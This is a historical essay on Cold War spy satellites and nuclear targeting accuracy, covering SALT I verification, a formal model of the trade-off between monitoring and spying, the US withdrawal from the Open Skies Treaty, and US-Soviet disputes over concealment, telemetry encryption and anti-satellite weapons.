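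Missile error and location error are independent, so planners combine them by squaring each one, adding the squares and taking the square root. The US Air Force's *Air Intelligence Digest* explained this rule in a March 1959 article, *Geodetic Control Gains Importance as Missile Accuracy Is Increased*. In its example, errors of 5,000 feet each make a total of about 7,000 feet. Cutting the missile error to 1,000 feet, which the article called a tremendous achievement, would still leave a total of over 5,000 feet.

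For the 300-meter lethal radius and the 200-meter missile, the results are as follows.

| Error in the silo's location | Combined error | Chance of destroying the silo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 200 m | 0.79 |
| 100 m | 224 m | 0.71 |
| 400 m | 447 m | 0.27 |

A 400-meter error in the target's location wastes most of the missile's accuracy, while a 100-meter error wastes fairly little. When the coordinates are bad, a second warhead also helps less than the formula might imply, because each missile has its own random error but both would be aimed at the same wrong spot.

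### Mapping the Soviet Union from orbit

At the start of the 1960s, location errors were often much larger than 400 meters. According to The Space Review's *Mapping the dark side of the world (part 1)*, the Soviet maps Americans had to rely on were often incomplete or deliberately inaccurate. American specialists could locate many parts of the Soviet Union only to within 2 or 3 nautical miles (3.7 to 5.6 kilometers), and the errors were larger for parts of China. When the intelligence analyst Dino Brugioni tried to help locate the Chinese nuclear test site at Lop Nor in the mid-1960s, the best sources he could find were a survey from the 1930s and Marco Polo's writings.

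With a location error of 3.7 kilometers, the warhead in the example would have less than a 1 percent chance of destroying the silo. The Air Force had more accurate positions for most of its listed targets. But according to the 1959 article, the error for about a fifth of them, including many important ones, was at least 2,000 feet (about 610 meters), and its upper limit was unknown. Even an error of 2,000 feet would cut the chance to about 14 percent.

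A sharp photograph showed where a silo was relative to a nearby river, but not where the river was relative to a launch site in North America. Different countries had surveyed their land from different starting points, and nobody had tied all these surveys into one world system. Calculating a position from the satellite's orbit and the time of the photograph left an error of several miles.

The United States built a separate mapping satellite, ARGON, but its first four missions failed in 1961. Meanwhile, Itek, the company that made CORONA's cameras, found just enough room in the CORONA spacecraft for a modified Hasselblad camera. From February 1962, this camera took one wide, blurry picture for every seven sharp ones from the main cameras, and specialists used the wide pictures to locate the sharp ones within their surroundings. A later version also photographed the stars at the same moment,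 which showed exactly where the camera was pointing.

In 1964 John McCone, the director of central intelligence, agreed that better mapping was important but insisted that it must never take precedence over the intelligence mission or compete with it for money. Mapping therefore had to share the spy satellites, as verification later did.

By 1969 the United States could locate any point on Earth to within 450 feet (137 meters) nine times out of ten, according to William Mahoney, an Air Force mapping specialist who worked on CORONA. The Space Review's *Mapping the dark side of the world (part 3)* quotes him as saying, "We put the cross hairs on the target that made our counterforce credible." Counterforce means attacking an enemy's weapons rather than its cities.

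HEXAGON's mapping camera improved on this. One lens photographed the ground while two others photographed the stars on either side. The star pictures gave the camera's exact orientation, and tracking stations gave the satellite's position. With this information, analysts could calculate the coordinates of any point they could identify in overlapping photographs. They also compared overlapping passes and adjusted the results until the coordinates of shared points agreed. They then transferred these coordinates to sharper photographs from other cameras.

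Burnett puts the error for points across Europe and Asia at 43 meters on the first mission, in 1973, and 21 meters on the 1979 mission. Most of the improvement came in 1978, when tracking from other satellites determined HEXAGON's orbit more precisely. These figures, like Mahoney's, are for the circle that contains 90 percent of the errors. The formula uses the circle that contains half of them, which is a little over half as wide, so Mahoney's 137 meters becomes about 75 and Burnett's 43 becomes about 24.

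The warhead in the example has a 0.74 chance of destroying the silo with a 75-meter location error, and almost the full 0.79 with a 24-meter error. By 1973, therefore, better maps could do little more for a missile that missed by 200 meters, though they could still help a more accurate weapon. Burnett lists cruise missiles, the Pershing II, and route planning for the SIOP, the American nuclear war plan, among the uses of digital maps made with the mapping camera's help. By late 1982 the program had produced more than 70,000 target positions.

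### How much the treaty changed what satellites collected

Verification was added to an existing satellite system. In August 1972, General Allen told the NRO's director that the tasking and scheduling of the photographic satellites would not change, at least in the near term. Two months later, Major Coyle wrote that collection would follow threats rather than treaties. One of his examples was multiple warheads, which would remain important to intelligence even if a treaty never banned them.

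Perry's finding that the United States had never designed a satellite for verification fits with this, but it doesn't show that nuclear targeting drove the designs. Perry blamed the attraction of new technology and the preferences of the institutions involved. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had no effective voice in choosing satellites. Project Fair, a five-volume study available by 1965, had looked at building a satellite for verification alone, and the NRO studied the idea again in 1969. Perry thought the existing satellites had served the treaties adequately so far, but doubted they would be enough in the 1980s, when the Soviets might have weapons that were easier to hide.

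The treaty did have some effect on collection. It had helped save HEXAGON from cancellation in 1969. The NRO also estimated that, in the worst case, monitoring an agreement would require six HEXAGON and six GAMBIT launches a year instead of four of each, adding $96 million for HEXAGON and $48 million for GAMBIT. The extra HEXAGONs would search built-up areas for mobile missile-defense launchers twice every six months, and the extra GAMBITs would photograph naval sites every two months. In September 1972 Allen argued that verification needs should decide which design changes to make to one signals satellite.

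But a study the NRO finished in April 1972 assumed no extra launches and found that treaty monitoring might affect the coverage of other targets in some circumstances. The Joint Chiefs had raised a similar objection in 1968, when they warned that relying on satellites alone for verification would divert resources from assessing threats. Officials were dividing up a limited supply of photographs, and a treaty gave them a reason to take more pictures of some places, although they would have photographed the missile fields anyway.

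American officials also knew that a satellite could look like preparation for an attack. Perry reports that one of the main arguments against flying imaging radar over the Soviet Union was that its pictures would be useful for a preemptive strike, so the Soviets might think the United States was planning one. He called the argument "somewhat tortured." Another objection was that radar would reveal no more than most photographs did. If so, the Soviets had at least as much reason to fear the camera satellites, which had been flying over them since 1960.

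### Moving targets and conventional war

A silo stays in place, so analysts can use one photograph of it for months, both to verify the treaty and to plan an attack. They can't do this with submarines and mobile missiles, which change position. Analysts could count submarines for the Interim Agreement by watching the shipyards, but the US Navy had to know where a submarine was that day to attack it.

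Film satellites were too slow for that sort of work because someone had to catch the capsule, develop the film and study it. KENNEN, which first flew in December 1976, sent its pictures down by radio in near-real time. In 1977 Perry listed it with HEXAGON and GAMBIT as one of the three chief instruments of verification. By June 1977, American officials were also discussing the tactical use of reconnaissance satellites. The armed forces developed programs called Tactical Exploitation of National Capabilities (TENCAP) to get satellite intelligence to commanders in the field. The Soviet Union had tested a radar satellite for watching the oceans. Verification can't have been that satellite's main purpose, because neither SALT agreement limited surface ships.

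The historian Aaron Bateman argues from newly declassified documents that satellites were part of what the Pentagon called an offset strategy, an effort to gain an edge over the Soviet Union through advanced technology. According to *Hunting the Red Bear* (2024), the Elliott School of International Affairs' summary of his article, this use of satellites helped bring on the space arms competition of the late Cold War. That makes sense, because if a satellite helps an enemy's army find targets, a country has a strong military reason to destroy it early in a war, even if it also verifies a treaty.

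Austin Long and Brendan Green argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that the United States became much better at tracking submarines and mobile missiles, during the Cold War and after it, than many analysts believed. These analysts had assumed that both were too hard to find for an enemy to destroy them in a first strike. *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* (Ford and Rosenberg 2005) describes how the Navy planned to use this ability. Its Maritime Strategy of the 1980s explicitly targeted Soviet missile submarines to put pressure on Moscow in a crisis or early in a war.

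Some of this evidence concerns sensors other than satellites. A camera in orbit can't see a submerged submarine, so the Navy tracked submarines largely by sound. Long and Green's work therefore shows how good American targeting intelligence was as a whole, and satellites were only one part of it.

### Gaddis and the case for stability

The Cold War historian John Lewis Gaddis took a more favorable view of the satellites in *The Long Peace* (1987). According to the bookseller Powell's, the book examines how the two countries fell into the habit of not shooting down each other's reconnaissance satellites, and argues that the postwar international system was relatively stable. Gaddis thought the "reconnaissance satellite regime," as he called it, contributed to this stability. Because each government could see roughly what weapons the other had, it was less likely to fear a surprise attack or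 to arm against missiles that did not exist. The CIA's steep cut in its estimate of Soviet ICBMs after satellite photographs arrived is good evidence for his view.

*Spying from Space*, a later study of many countries, examined whether satellites help attackers or defenders more. The researchers wrote for the Lowy Institute that satellites make surprise attacks harder and appear to have made the world more peaceful. But their argument is mainly about invasions. An army massing at a border is easy to photograph, while missiles already in their silos need few visible preparations before a launch.

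Gaddis can be right about stability even if the satellites were also used to pick targets, because his argument requires that each side keep a survivable force, meaning weapons it could still use after an enemy's first strike. Better maps made an attack on silos far more destructive without making it safe to launch. If an attacker sent one warhead at each of 1,000 silos like the one in the example, about 730 would survive with a location error of 400 meters, and about 210 with perfect coordinates. Two warheads per silo, with perfect coordinates and no failures, would still leave about 44 silos, and submarines at sea would be unaffected.

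Long and Green's findings put that condition in doubt, because submarines and mobile missiles were supposed to be the weapons that would survive a first strike. But finding these weapons more often than experts believed possible is still far from finding nearly all of them in the same hour, and an attacker who missed even a few would risk losing cities. A review of their article for ISSF, a forum for research on international security, therefore overstates the findings when it takes them to mean that a lack of intelligence is no obstacle to a first strike.

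The two views also fit different circumstances. In an ordinary year, satellites gave both governments fairly reliable counts of each other's weapons and little reason to panic. In a crisis, Soviet leaders who suspected the Americans could find their submarines would have had a reason to fire early, and a current count of silos would not have reassured them. Gaddis's case is therefore stronger for the 1960s and early 1970s, when the main benefit was an accurate count of fixed missiles, than for the 1980s, when the United States was openly preparing to hunt the weapons meant to survive a first strike.

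## Why each side accepted being watched

In a top-secret 1963 paper for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, American analysts wrote that Moscow kept refusing inspectors because access to Soviet territory "might yield additional target information" and so help the United States attack Soviet weapons. Nine years later, Moscow signed agreements that protected American satellites, even though they were also collecting target information. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) cites the 1963 paper in support of a theory that explains both Moscow's refusal of inspectors and its acceptance of satellites.

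Two rivals who both agreed to build fewer weapons would save money. Yet Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts only about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, not many more than the number of wars between states. Coe and Vaynman attribute this scarcity to what inspections reveal rather than to fear of cheating, the usual explanation. They argue that a state can always prove it is keeping an agreement by letting the other side look, but whoever looks sees other things too. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base.

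### The model

In the model, two states are dividing something they both want. The arming state could build new weapons, which the monitoring state wants to prevent. In each round, the monitoring state either takes a costly step, such as war, sanctions or building more weapons itself, or offers a division. The arming state decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it also decides whether to invest secretly in weapons.

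The investment costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If the investment fails, the monitoring state still detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when the arming state has opened itself to monitoring. Opening up can also improve the monitoring state's prospects in a war or an arms race.

In what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, the monitoring state relies on its own spies and sensors. Such a deal is possible if:

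δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is what the two states together save by keeping the deal. G is how much better off the arming state would be with the new weapons than if the other side caught it and the deal collapsed. The discount factor δ is below 1 because gains in the next round count for less than gains now. The left side is the most a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

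In an example with invented numbers, everything in dispute is worth 100 over time. A conflict would leave the monitoring state with 66 and the arming state with 30, and would destroy the other 4. New weapons would raise the arming state's 30 to 70. Each attempt to build them costs 1 and works one time in ten, and δ is 0.9. S is then 4 and G is 40, so cheating has an expected gain of 2.6. The deal holds only if the monitoring state would detect at least 69 percent of failed attempts.

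If the monitoring state's own sensors are not that good, the arming state has to let inspectors in, and the second condition is that this access must not help the monitoring state so much that it would rather fight than keep the deal. In the example, the deal can hold only if access raises what the monitoring state would get from fighting from 66 to no more than about 67. The arming state could always shut the inspectors out and start building, which is worth almost 33 to it, so above 67 no division of the 100 satisfies both states.

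There is therefore a minimum level of monitoring that deters cheating and a maximum that the watched state can safely accept. A deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. If inspectors need to visit ten bases to catch cheating, but visiting six would show the other side how to win a war, no number of visits will work.

The model implies that if monitoring revealed nothing of military value, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. This conclusion depends on the strong assumptions that monitoring costs nothing and that each state knows exactly what the other stands to gain or lose.

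### Battleships, palaces and a factory gate

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on arms races that account for almost 40 percent of all military spending in the past two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would hear about one without sending inspectors. Limits on air forces would have needed inspections because civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to making bombers. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have revealed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard," meaning how few military supplies it had.

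After the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors in Iraq wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to the Special Security Office, which concealed the weapons programs. But Saddam lived in the palaces and the office guarded him, while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. The CIA had already infiltrated inspection teams. Saddam obstructed the visits, and senior American officials concluded that he was hiding weapons programs, though Iraq had suspended them by 1996. This is good evidence for the trade-off, but the model assumes that American officials knew how much Saddam had to fear from inspections, and they largely failed to see it.

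The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the most useful comparison with SALT I. It banned American and Soviet intermediate-range land-based missiles. Satellites could easily miss these missiles because they traveled on mobile launchers. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere," then realized that Soviet inspectors would have the same access to American factories, including those working on stealth technology. The CIA recommended against any inspections.

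One Soviet factory was especially difficult to monitor because it made both the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, which had identical first stages. Coe and Vaynman describe how American experts devised a scanner at the factory gate that checked the size of the second stage without anyone opening the canister. Inspectors could tell which missile was leaving but learn little else about it, so the Soviets gave up less military information for the same assurance.

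Soviet leaders had also reconsidered how much they needed to hide. In 1986 the head of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, objected to inspections of Soviet forces in Europe because outsiders would "see all that shame," by which he meant the weakness and disorganization of the divisions. The Politburo overruled him because its political members had decided that inspections would embarrass the army more than they would endanger the country. In her later book, Vaynman adds that doubts about a rival's intentions can make agreements more likely. A state that is sure its rival will cheat won't sign an agreement, but political change in the rival country can make it less sure, and it may then risk signing if it can monitor closely.

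*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman 2021) applies the trade-off to small satellites, drones, artificial intelligence and 3-D printing. Vaynman argues that better monitoring technology does not always make agreements easier, because it may also improve spying. The effect depends on how much a state can learn without the other's help, how easily the other can hide things, and whether the monitoring state can show that it controls what it collects. The scanner at the factory gate met this last condition fairly well, although the Soviets later complained that its images were several centimeters larger than the treaty allowed. A spy satellite meets it very poorly, because the country below cannot check what the camera records.

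### Was SALT I a closed deal?

Coe and Vaynman classify SALT I as a closed deal. They argue that each country's own satellites were good enough to deter cheating, so neither had to open itself to inspection and the trade-off did not arise. They contrast it with a 1964 American proposal to freeze the numbers of missiles, bombers and missile defenses, which would have required inspections. The Soviets refused, and American officials privately decided they did not want inspectors in their own missile factories either. According to Coe and Vaynman, SALT I succeeded after the freeze had failed because the United States had launched spy satellites in the meantime.

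The dates don't support this. CORONA and GAMBIT were already in use when the United States proposed the freeze. Coe and Vaynman's appendix also dates SALT I to 1979, the year of the second SALT treaty, which makes the gap between the two negotiations fifteen years instead of eight.

A weaker version of the argument is still plausible. By 1972 American officials could judge the satellites by more than a decade of photographs. The negotiators had also switched from limiting missiles to limiting launchers, which satellites could count.

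But good satellites, which made an agreement possible in 1972, do not explain why either government wanted one. The Soviet Union had more reason to want an agreement than it did in 1964, when, as Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a footnote, a freeze would have left it behind in numbers of weapons. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that the question of whether rivals are willing to negotiate at all comes before the question of how to enforce an agreement. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, thinks the two superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance of world politics. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes between disarmament, stability and advantage over the rival, and says Nixon had several aims of his own in the ABM Treaty.

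SALT I also required both governments to open up a little. The second paragraph of each verification article barred them from blinding each other's satellites. Coe and Vaynman count carrying out activities "without concealment" from the other side's intelligence as a form of cooperation, and the third paragraph required some of that. The trade-off therefore applied to these parts of the agreement.

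### Why the satellites were tolerable in 1972

In 1972, a country could let satellites photograph its missile silos without becoming vulnerable to a disarming strike. Even if an American president had known the coordinates of every Soviet silo, he could not have expected to escape retaliation, because Soviet submarines and some of the silos would have survived a first strike. In the model's terms, the photographs did little to improve the outcome the United States could expect from a war.

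Critics can object that silos became vulnerable as missiles became more accurate. The earlier example of an attack on 1,000 silos shows the effect of accuracy when the attacker knows each silo's position to within 75 meters, roughly the American standard of 1969. About 255 silos survive if the warheads have a circular error of 200 meters, but only about 18 survive if that error falls to 100 meters.

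The objection is right about silos, but it does not show that Moscow should have refused to sign. With a location error of 400 meters, about 690 silos would survive even the more accurate warheads, so such an attack required good coordinates. But the United States already had them by 1972, and silos can't move. HEXAGON's mapping camera later cut the location error to about 24 meters, which would reduce the survivors from 18 to about 3, a small change compared with the effect of the better missiles.

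The objection is more serious for submarines and mobile missiles. Gottemoeller (2021), in *The Standstill Conundrum*, warns that new sensors and big data analysis may make both detectable, so that states could no longer be sure of retaliating after a first strike. Gottemoeller was the chief American negotiator of New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons. If she is right, states would find a rule protecting the sensors that track these weapons much harder to accept than the 1972 rule.

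It also helped that both countries had satellites. Each could watch the other in return, and each risked losing its own satellites if it attacked the other's. American cameras were sharper, but Moscow needed photographs less. Better missile accuracy did not remove the fear of losing satellites, but it could make that loss worth accepting in a war if the other country depended more on satellites to find its targets.

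Refusing to sign SALT I would not have stopped satellite photography. The Soviet Union had tested an anti-satellite weapon by 1970, but using it on an American satellite would have been a visible attack, and Washington might have taken it for the start of a war. In peacetime the Soviets would also have gained little, because the United States would still have had the coordinates of silos it had already photographed. There was more to gain in a crisis, when a commander might want to destroy the enemy's satellites before they located his mobile missiles.

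The agreements revealed very little new, since the NRO was already photographing the missile fields. The main new burden was the ban on deliberate concealment, which became heavier as missiles grew more accurate, because a government with vulnerable silos has a stronger reason to hide its launchers. But the Interim Agreement's limit on land-based missiles applied only to fixed launchers, so a government could have built mobile ones and hidden them without violating the text.

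The most important of these conditions was probably that neither country could quietly stop the satellites. This was true whether or not Soviet leaders believed their silos would survive an attack. When Moscow could keep foreigners out by saying no, as with the inspection flights Eisenhower proposed in 1955 and inspectors in the 1960s, it usually did.

### The Open Skies Treaty and the American withdrawal

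President George H. W. Bush revived Eisenhower's plan in 1989, and the United States, Canada and 22 European countries signed a version of it, the Treaty on Open Skies, on 24 March 1992. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2020), the treaty took effect on 1 January 2002 and grew to 34 members, and its members had flown 1,500 observation flights by early October 2019.

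The treaty let unarmed aircraft fly over a member's entire territory to observe military forces. Each country had a quota of flights, the aircraft could carry only agreed types of sensors, and the observed country could get copies of whatever they recorded. These rules gave the observed country much more control over the information collected than it had with satellites. The treaty did not limit any weapons. Its members were supposed to benefit by fearing each other less.

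On 21 May 2020, US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced that the United States would leave the Open Skies Treaty. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Withdraw from Open Skies Treaty*, he complained mostly about Russia's restrictions on flights. Russia limited missions over Kaliningrad, its territory on the Baltic, to 500 kilometers and kept aircraft out of a 10-kilometer corridor along its border with the Georgian regions of South Ossetia and Abkhazia. It had also refused an American and Canadian flight in September 2019.

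Pompeo's statement added that Moscow "appears to use Open Skies imagery" to support a doctrine of attacking critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe with precision-guided conventional weapons. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Statement on Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal* warned only that Russia "may use it for military targeting." Neither statement gave an example.

Defenders of the treaty doubted that this was the real reason. According to Lawfare's *The U.S. Will Exit the Open Skies Treaty and It's Unclear Why*, American officials had apparently not raised the infrastructure concern internally or at the treaty's monthly meetings. The article also pointed out a contradiction among the treaty's critics, who argued both that the flights gave an unfair advantage and that they were useless because Google Earth had sharper images.

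Other defenders stressed what the United States and its allies would lose. DW's *US to withdraw from Open Skies transparency pact* reported that former European military and defense chiefs called a withdrawal a blow to security, and that leading Democrats warned that European allies relied on the photographs to monitor Russian forces. In the Arms Control Association's *Open Skies Treaty Pullout An Irresponsible National Security Misstep*, Kingston Reif, the group's director for disarmament policy, called the treaty especially important in responding to Russia's aggression against Ukraine. The association also accused the administration of breaking a law requiring 120 days' notice to Congress.

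The allegation about targeting is plausible. Power stations and pipelines stay in one place, and nobody can harden all of them like missile silos, so a photograph could help an attacker. But Russia had its own satellites and could buy commercial images, so the flights probably added little. Pompeo also said the United States might reconsider if Russia returned to full compliance. Letting American aircraft fly freely over Kaliningrad would not have stopped Russia from choosing targets from its own photographs, so the offer suggests that targeting was not the deciding issue.

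A simpler explanation is that the United States had little to gain from staying. Its satellites already supplied much of what the flights collected, while many of its allies had nothing comparable. Even a small risk from Russian aircraft could then seem to outweigh the benefit. This fits Coe and Vaynman's theory, but the case is weak evidence that monitoring had made the United States seriously easier to attack.

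The withdrawal took effect on 22 November 2020, and Russia left the following year. The United States could end the Russian flights by leaving the treaty because aircraft need permission to enter a country's airspace. Russian satellites needed no permission and could go on photographing the same power stations.

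## Disputes over interference and concealment after 1972

The 1972 agreements banned the United States and the Soviet Union from interfering with each other's spy satellites or hiding things from them, but the clauses left room for dispute. The two governments argued mostly in private, in the Standing Consultative Commission in Geneva. By 1979 each had accused the other there of hiding things, but neither had accused the other of attacking or jamming a satellite.

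The fullest account of these disputes is the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). It contains declassified testimony by the first two American commissioners, Sidney Graybeal and Robert Buchheim, and a State Department report on each complaint. The Senate was then considering a second agreement, SALT II, which the State Department wanted approved, so the department's report is partly a defense of SALT I.

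### How a complaint reached the other side

The commission first met in May 1973 and then at least twice a year. On the American side, a complaint started with intelligence analysts, who reported what the Soviets were doing but did not judge whether it was a violation. An interagency group studied the evidence and gave the president options. The president decided whether to complain, and the commissioner acted on his instructions.

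The group had to consider whether a complaint would expose a source. If the Americans described exactly what was wrong at a site, the Soviets might work out how sharp the photographs were or which signals the Americans had intercepted, and hide the next site better. A senior intelligence officer sat with the delegation to advise on what it could reveal. Graybeal said he knew of no case in which protecting a source had stopped the United States from raising a complaint. He also thought Soviet uncertainty about American sensors was one of the best deterrents to cheating, which was another reason to reveal little.

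A complaint about radar shows the process at its best. In 1973 and 1974, the United States saw signs that the Soviets were using the radar of the SA-5 anti-aircraft missile to track ballistic missiles. The ABM Treaty forbade testing anti-aircraft equipment as a missile defense. The United States raised the matter once it was sure of its facts and, according to Graybeal, did not reveal how it knew. The Soviets denied any forbidden test and said that the treaty did not limit radars used for safety or measurement at test ranges, but the activity stopped soon afterward.

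The commission's rules kept its proceedings private, and both commissioners thought this helped. Buchheim said the Soviets would tolerate almost any accusation in private, even the word "cheating," but not in public. The Americans raised their first complaints at a special session in early 1975. Before the session, several American publications ran stories about supposed Soviet violations, and the Soviets then complained about the publicity.

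The Soviets also tried to match American complaints with their own. Buchheim told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that the commission spent only a small part of its time on compliance, but that close to half of that part went to American conduct. One Soviet complaint concerned 177 launchers for Atlas and Titan I missiles, which the United States had retired by the end of 1966. Buchheim was sympathetic, because the Americans had not destroyed these launchers as thoroughly as they expected the Soviets to destroy theirs. "We find absolutely nothing wrong with that because we are the good guys," he said. Graybeal was less sympathetic, because he thought the Soviets knew perfectly well that the launchers were harmless.

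### Camouflage and missile shelters

During 1974 the Soviets substantially increased their concealment of strategic weapons programs, according to the State Department's report. The concealment did not prevent the United States from verifying either agreement, but American officials feared that it eventually would, and they told the Soviets so. In early 1975 the American officials concluded that the concealment was no longer spreading.

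Perry's secret 1977 study was less reassuring. It found that Soviet concealment had increased after 1968 and become still more widespread after 1972, and described it as expanding through 1976, beyond the point at which the State Department thought it had leveled off. Perry and the State Department may have been counting different things, since the State Department looked only at strategic weapons programs. Their purposes also differed, as Perry was studying how the agreements might fail, while the State Department was explaining to the public why they had worked.

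By 1975 the Soviets had learned to tell the American satellites apart. HEXAGON and the sharper GAMBIT usually orbited at different angles to the equator. The Americans twice swapped the two orbits. The first swap apparently fooled the Soviet trackers, and GAMBIT photographed things that the Soviets had been hiding from it. The trackers later caught on, and the Soviets then left some equipment in the open when HEXAGON passed over but covered or removed it when GAMBIT was due.

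It is hard to call this a clear violation, because the concealment rule covers only measures that impede verification, and HEXAGON could show details of about 2.5 feet, which was enough to count missile silos. The finer detail that the Soviets hid from GAMBIT would often have been more useful for judging a weapon's performance than for counting it. They may have been leaving the Americans enough to check the treaty while denying them some of the other intelligence that the same satellites collected. But some violations would be visible only in close-up images. For example, an anti-aircraft missile secretly upgraded to shoot down ballistic missiles might look ordinary in HEXAGON's images.

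In early 1977 the Soviets put a large net over a silo they were converting at a test range. The United States objected that a net could conceal an increase in the silo's size, which the Interim Agreement limited. The Soviets answered that the agreement did not apply to this work, but they then took the net down.

The United States behaved much the same way when the Soviets accused it of concealment. From 1962 to 1972, American crews had put shelters of 300 or 700 square feet over Minuteman missile silos to keep out the weather while they built and modernized the silos. In 1973, they began using prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet for modernization and hardening work. Between four and twelve of these were in place at any time, each for ten days to four weeks. The Soviets called this deliberate concealment. The Americans replied that the rule did not forbid the shelters because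 their only purpose was to keep out the weather.

Graybeal considered the large American shelters over missile silos the one legitimate Soviet complaint. The concealment rule exempted construction practices already current in 1972. The Americans were using shelters then, but the later ones were nearly four times as large. Soviet analysts could not tell from satellite images whether the crews underneath were sheltering from the snow or enlarging the silos.

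In early 1977 the United States cut the size of the shelters by almost half, but they were still about twice as large as the biggest ones used before 1972. The Soviets said the smaller shelters also blocked their view. They raised the matter again in November 1978, during the SALT II negotiations, because they could not tell silos for the single-warhead Minuteman II from silos for the Minuteman III, which carried several warheads. The United States stopped using the shelters in May 1979, and the two governments agreed in Article XV of SALT II that neither would cover its silos with shelters that impeded verification. The Americans maintained throughout that they had never broken the rule.

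Both governments evidently found it much easier to change a practice than to admit it was wrong. The commission suited them because it could not issue rulings, so either side could end a disputed practice without being found at fault. The lack of rulings also left no agreed precedent about what the rule required when the next dispute began.

### Encrypted telemetry

The 1972 articles did not mention telemetry, and the Soviets began encrypting some of it. *Prospects for SALT Verification and Breakout Warning*, which William Harris wrote as a companion to his RAND colleague Perry's study, lists encryption among the new Soviet concealment practices of 1972 to 1977, along with solid covers over new construction and over floating docks for submarines.

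The Interim Agreement expired in October 1977, before SALT II was ready. Harris also pointed out that signing it again with a new starting date could have widened the exemption for "current" practices to cover everything the Soviets had started doing since 1972. The two governments instead extended the old agreement by declaration, which Harris thought preserved the American chance to restrict encryption in SALT II.

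Officially, the United States did not consider the encryption a violation. The State Department reported that encryption would violate the Interim Agreement if it impeded verification, but that it had not done so. This was reasonable for an agreement that mostly limited launchers, since silos and submarines can be counted in photographs without telemetry.

SALT II, formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), was much harder to verify with photographs than SALT I. It classified missiles as heavy or light partly by throw-weight, the load a missile carries, which does not show in a photograph of a silo. But analysts who could read a rocket's acceleration from telemetry and estimate its thrust could calculate the mass its engine was pushing, because acceleration depends on thrust and mass.

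The treaty also limited multiple warheads, which the 1972 negotiators had not done. If either country flight-tested a type of missile with two or more independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying them, whether or not it did. Analysts no longer had to know what each missile carried, but they had to follow the tests closely, which made telemetry more valuable.

Under the compromise in Article XV, each country could keep encrypting telemetry, but neither could deliberately deny the other information when this would impede verification. The treaty did not list the data that verification required. Graybeal defended similar vagueness in the 1972 clause. He argued that an exact list would have revealed to the Soviets which channels the Americans needed and made it harder to object to something the drafters had not thought of.

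He was right that a list would have exposed sources, but leaving it out only postponed the problem. If the Americans complained that encryption was impeding verification, the Soviets could ask which measurements they were missing. Answering would reveal what the Americans could intercept and what they had failed to learn by other means, but if they refused, the Soviets could fairly say that they had no idea what to change. Graybeal expected telemetry to be among the most sensitive and dangerous subjects the commission would face under SALT II, and he warned of a "slippery slope" once the Americans began explaining what they needed.

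### Gas fires and suspicious failures

In 1975 American officials investigated signs that something in the Soviet Union had illuminated American satellites. The press reported that the Soviets had blinded them, perhaps with lasers. Blinding a satellite used for verification would have broken the non-interference rule. Analysts concluded that the source was several large fires along broken natural gas pipelines, and that the satellites' ability to monitor the Soviet Union had not suffered. Officials gave this explanation to reporters, and the United States did not raise the matter with the Soviets.

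The explanation is plausible because satellites that warn of missile attacks detect the infrared glow of rocket exhaust, and burning gas also gives off a great deal of infrared. But outsiders had to take the conclusion largely on trust, because the readings that could have settled the question would also have revealed how sensitive the satellites were.

Perry worried about the opposite mistake, that the Soviets would disable a satellite and the Americans would blame a malfunction. After an obvious attack, Washington would know that arms control had failed. If a satellite simply stopped working, Washington would be suspicious but have no good basis for acting. Meanwhile, the Soviets could deploy new weapons unseen, using equipment they had already built and stored in secret.

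Improvements in American satellites had made such a gap in coverage more dangerous. In the late 1960s the United States was launching CORONA and GAMBIT satellites nearly every month, and a CORONA mission cost about $10 million. A HEXAGON mission cost roughly ten times as much, and the satellite stayed in orbit for months. By 1977 the United States planned to launch only one or two HEXAGONs and one or two GAMBITs a year, and it had very few spares. Normally, only 60 to 90 days a year passed without a satellite of either type in orbit, and those days came in short stretches. Losing one satellite could turn a short gap into a long one. Perry thought the Soviets could exploit such a gap with any strategic weapon they could prepare in secret and then deploy within about nine months.

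Perry suggested keeping backup satellites ready to launch, which would shorten the gap in coverage and help show what had caused it. Suppose one satellite in twenty fails naturally soon after launch. If the failures are independent, the chance of two in a row is one in 400, so losing the replacement as well would look much more like sabotage. Perry gave no such figures, but he made the same point when he wrote that repeated interference with the backups would probably be noticed.

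The released parts of Perry's study give no example of such an attack, and he called the threat "perhaps unlikely." The Soviets would have had to hide years of preparation and then cause a failure that left no trace. His argument is still serious, because a government can enforce the non-interference rule only if it can tell whether the other side has broken it. The ABM Treaty instructed the commission to consider "unintended interference," so a government could report an accident to it, but there was no agreed way to prove that one had happened.

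### Weapons against satellites

The 1972 rule allowed the Soviets to have an anti-satellite weapon, so they did not need to disguise it. In 1979 the State Department told critics that the Soviet program was not a violation, and added that the Soviets had never used the weapon against American NTM. A government could therefore build and practice with such a weapon for years without breaking the rule, as long as it did not fire it at the other side's satellites.

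The Soviet anti-satellite weapon was a satellite that entered an orbit close to its target's, reached the target within one or two trips around the Earth and exploded, throwing out fragments. It could reach the low orbits where photographic satellites fly. The Soviets stopped testing it at the end of 1971, possibly to build goodwill for the SALT talks, and started again in February 1976.

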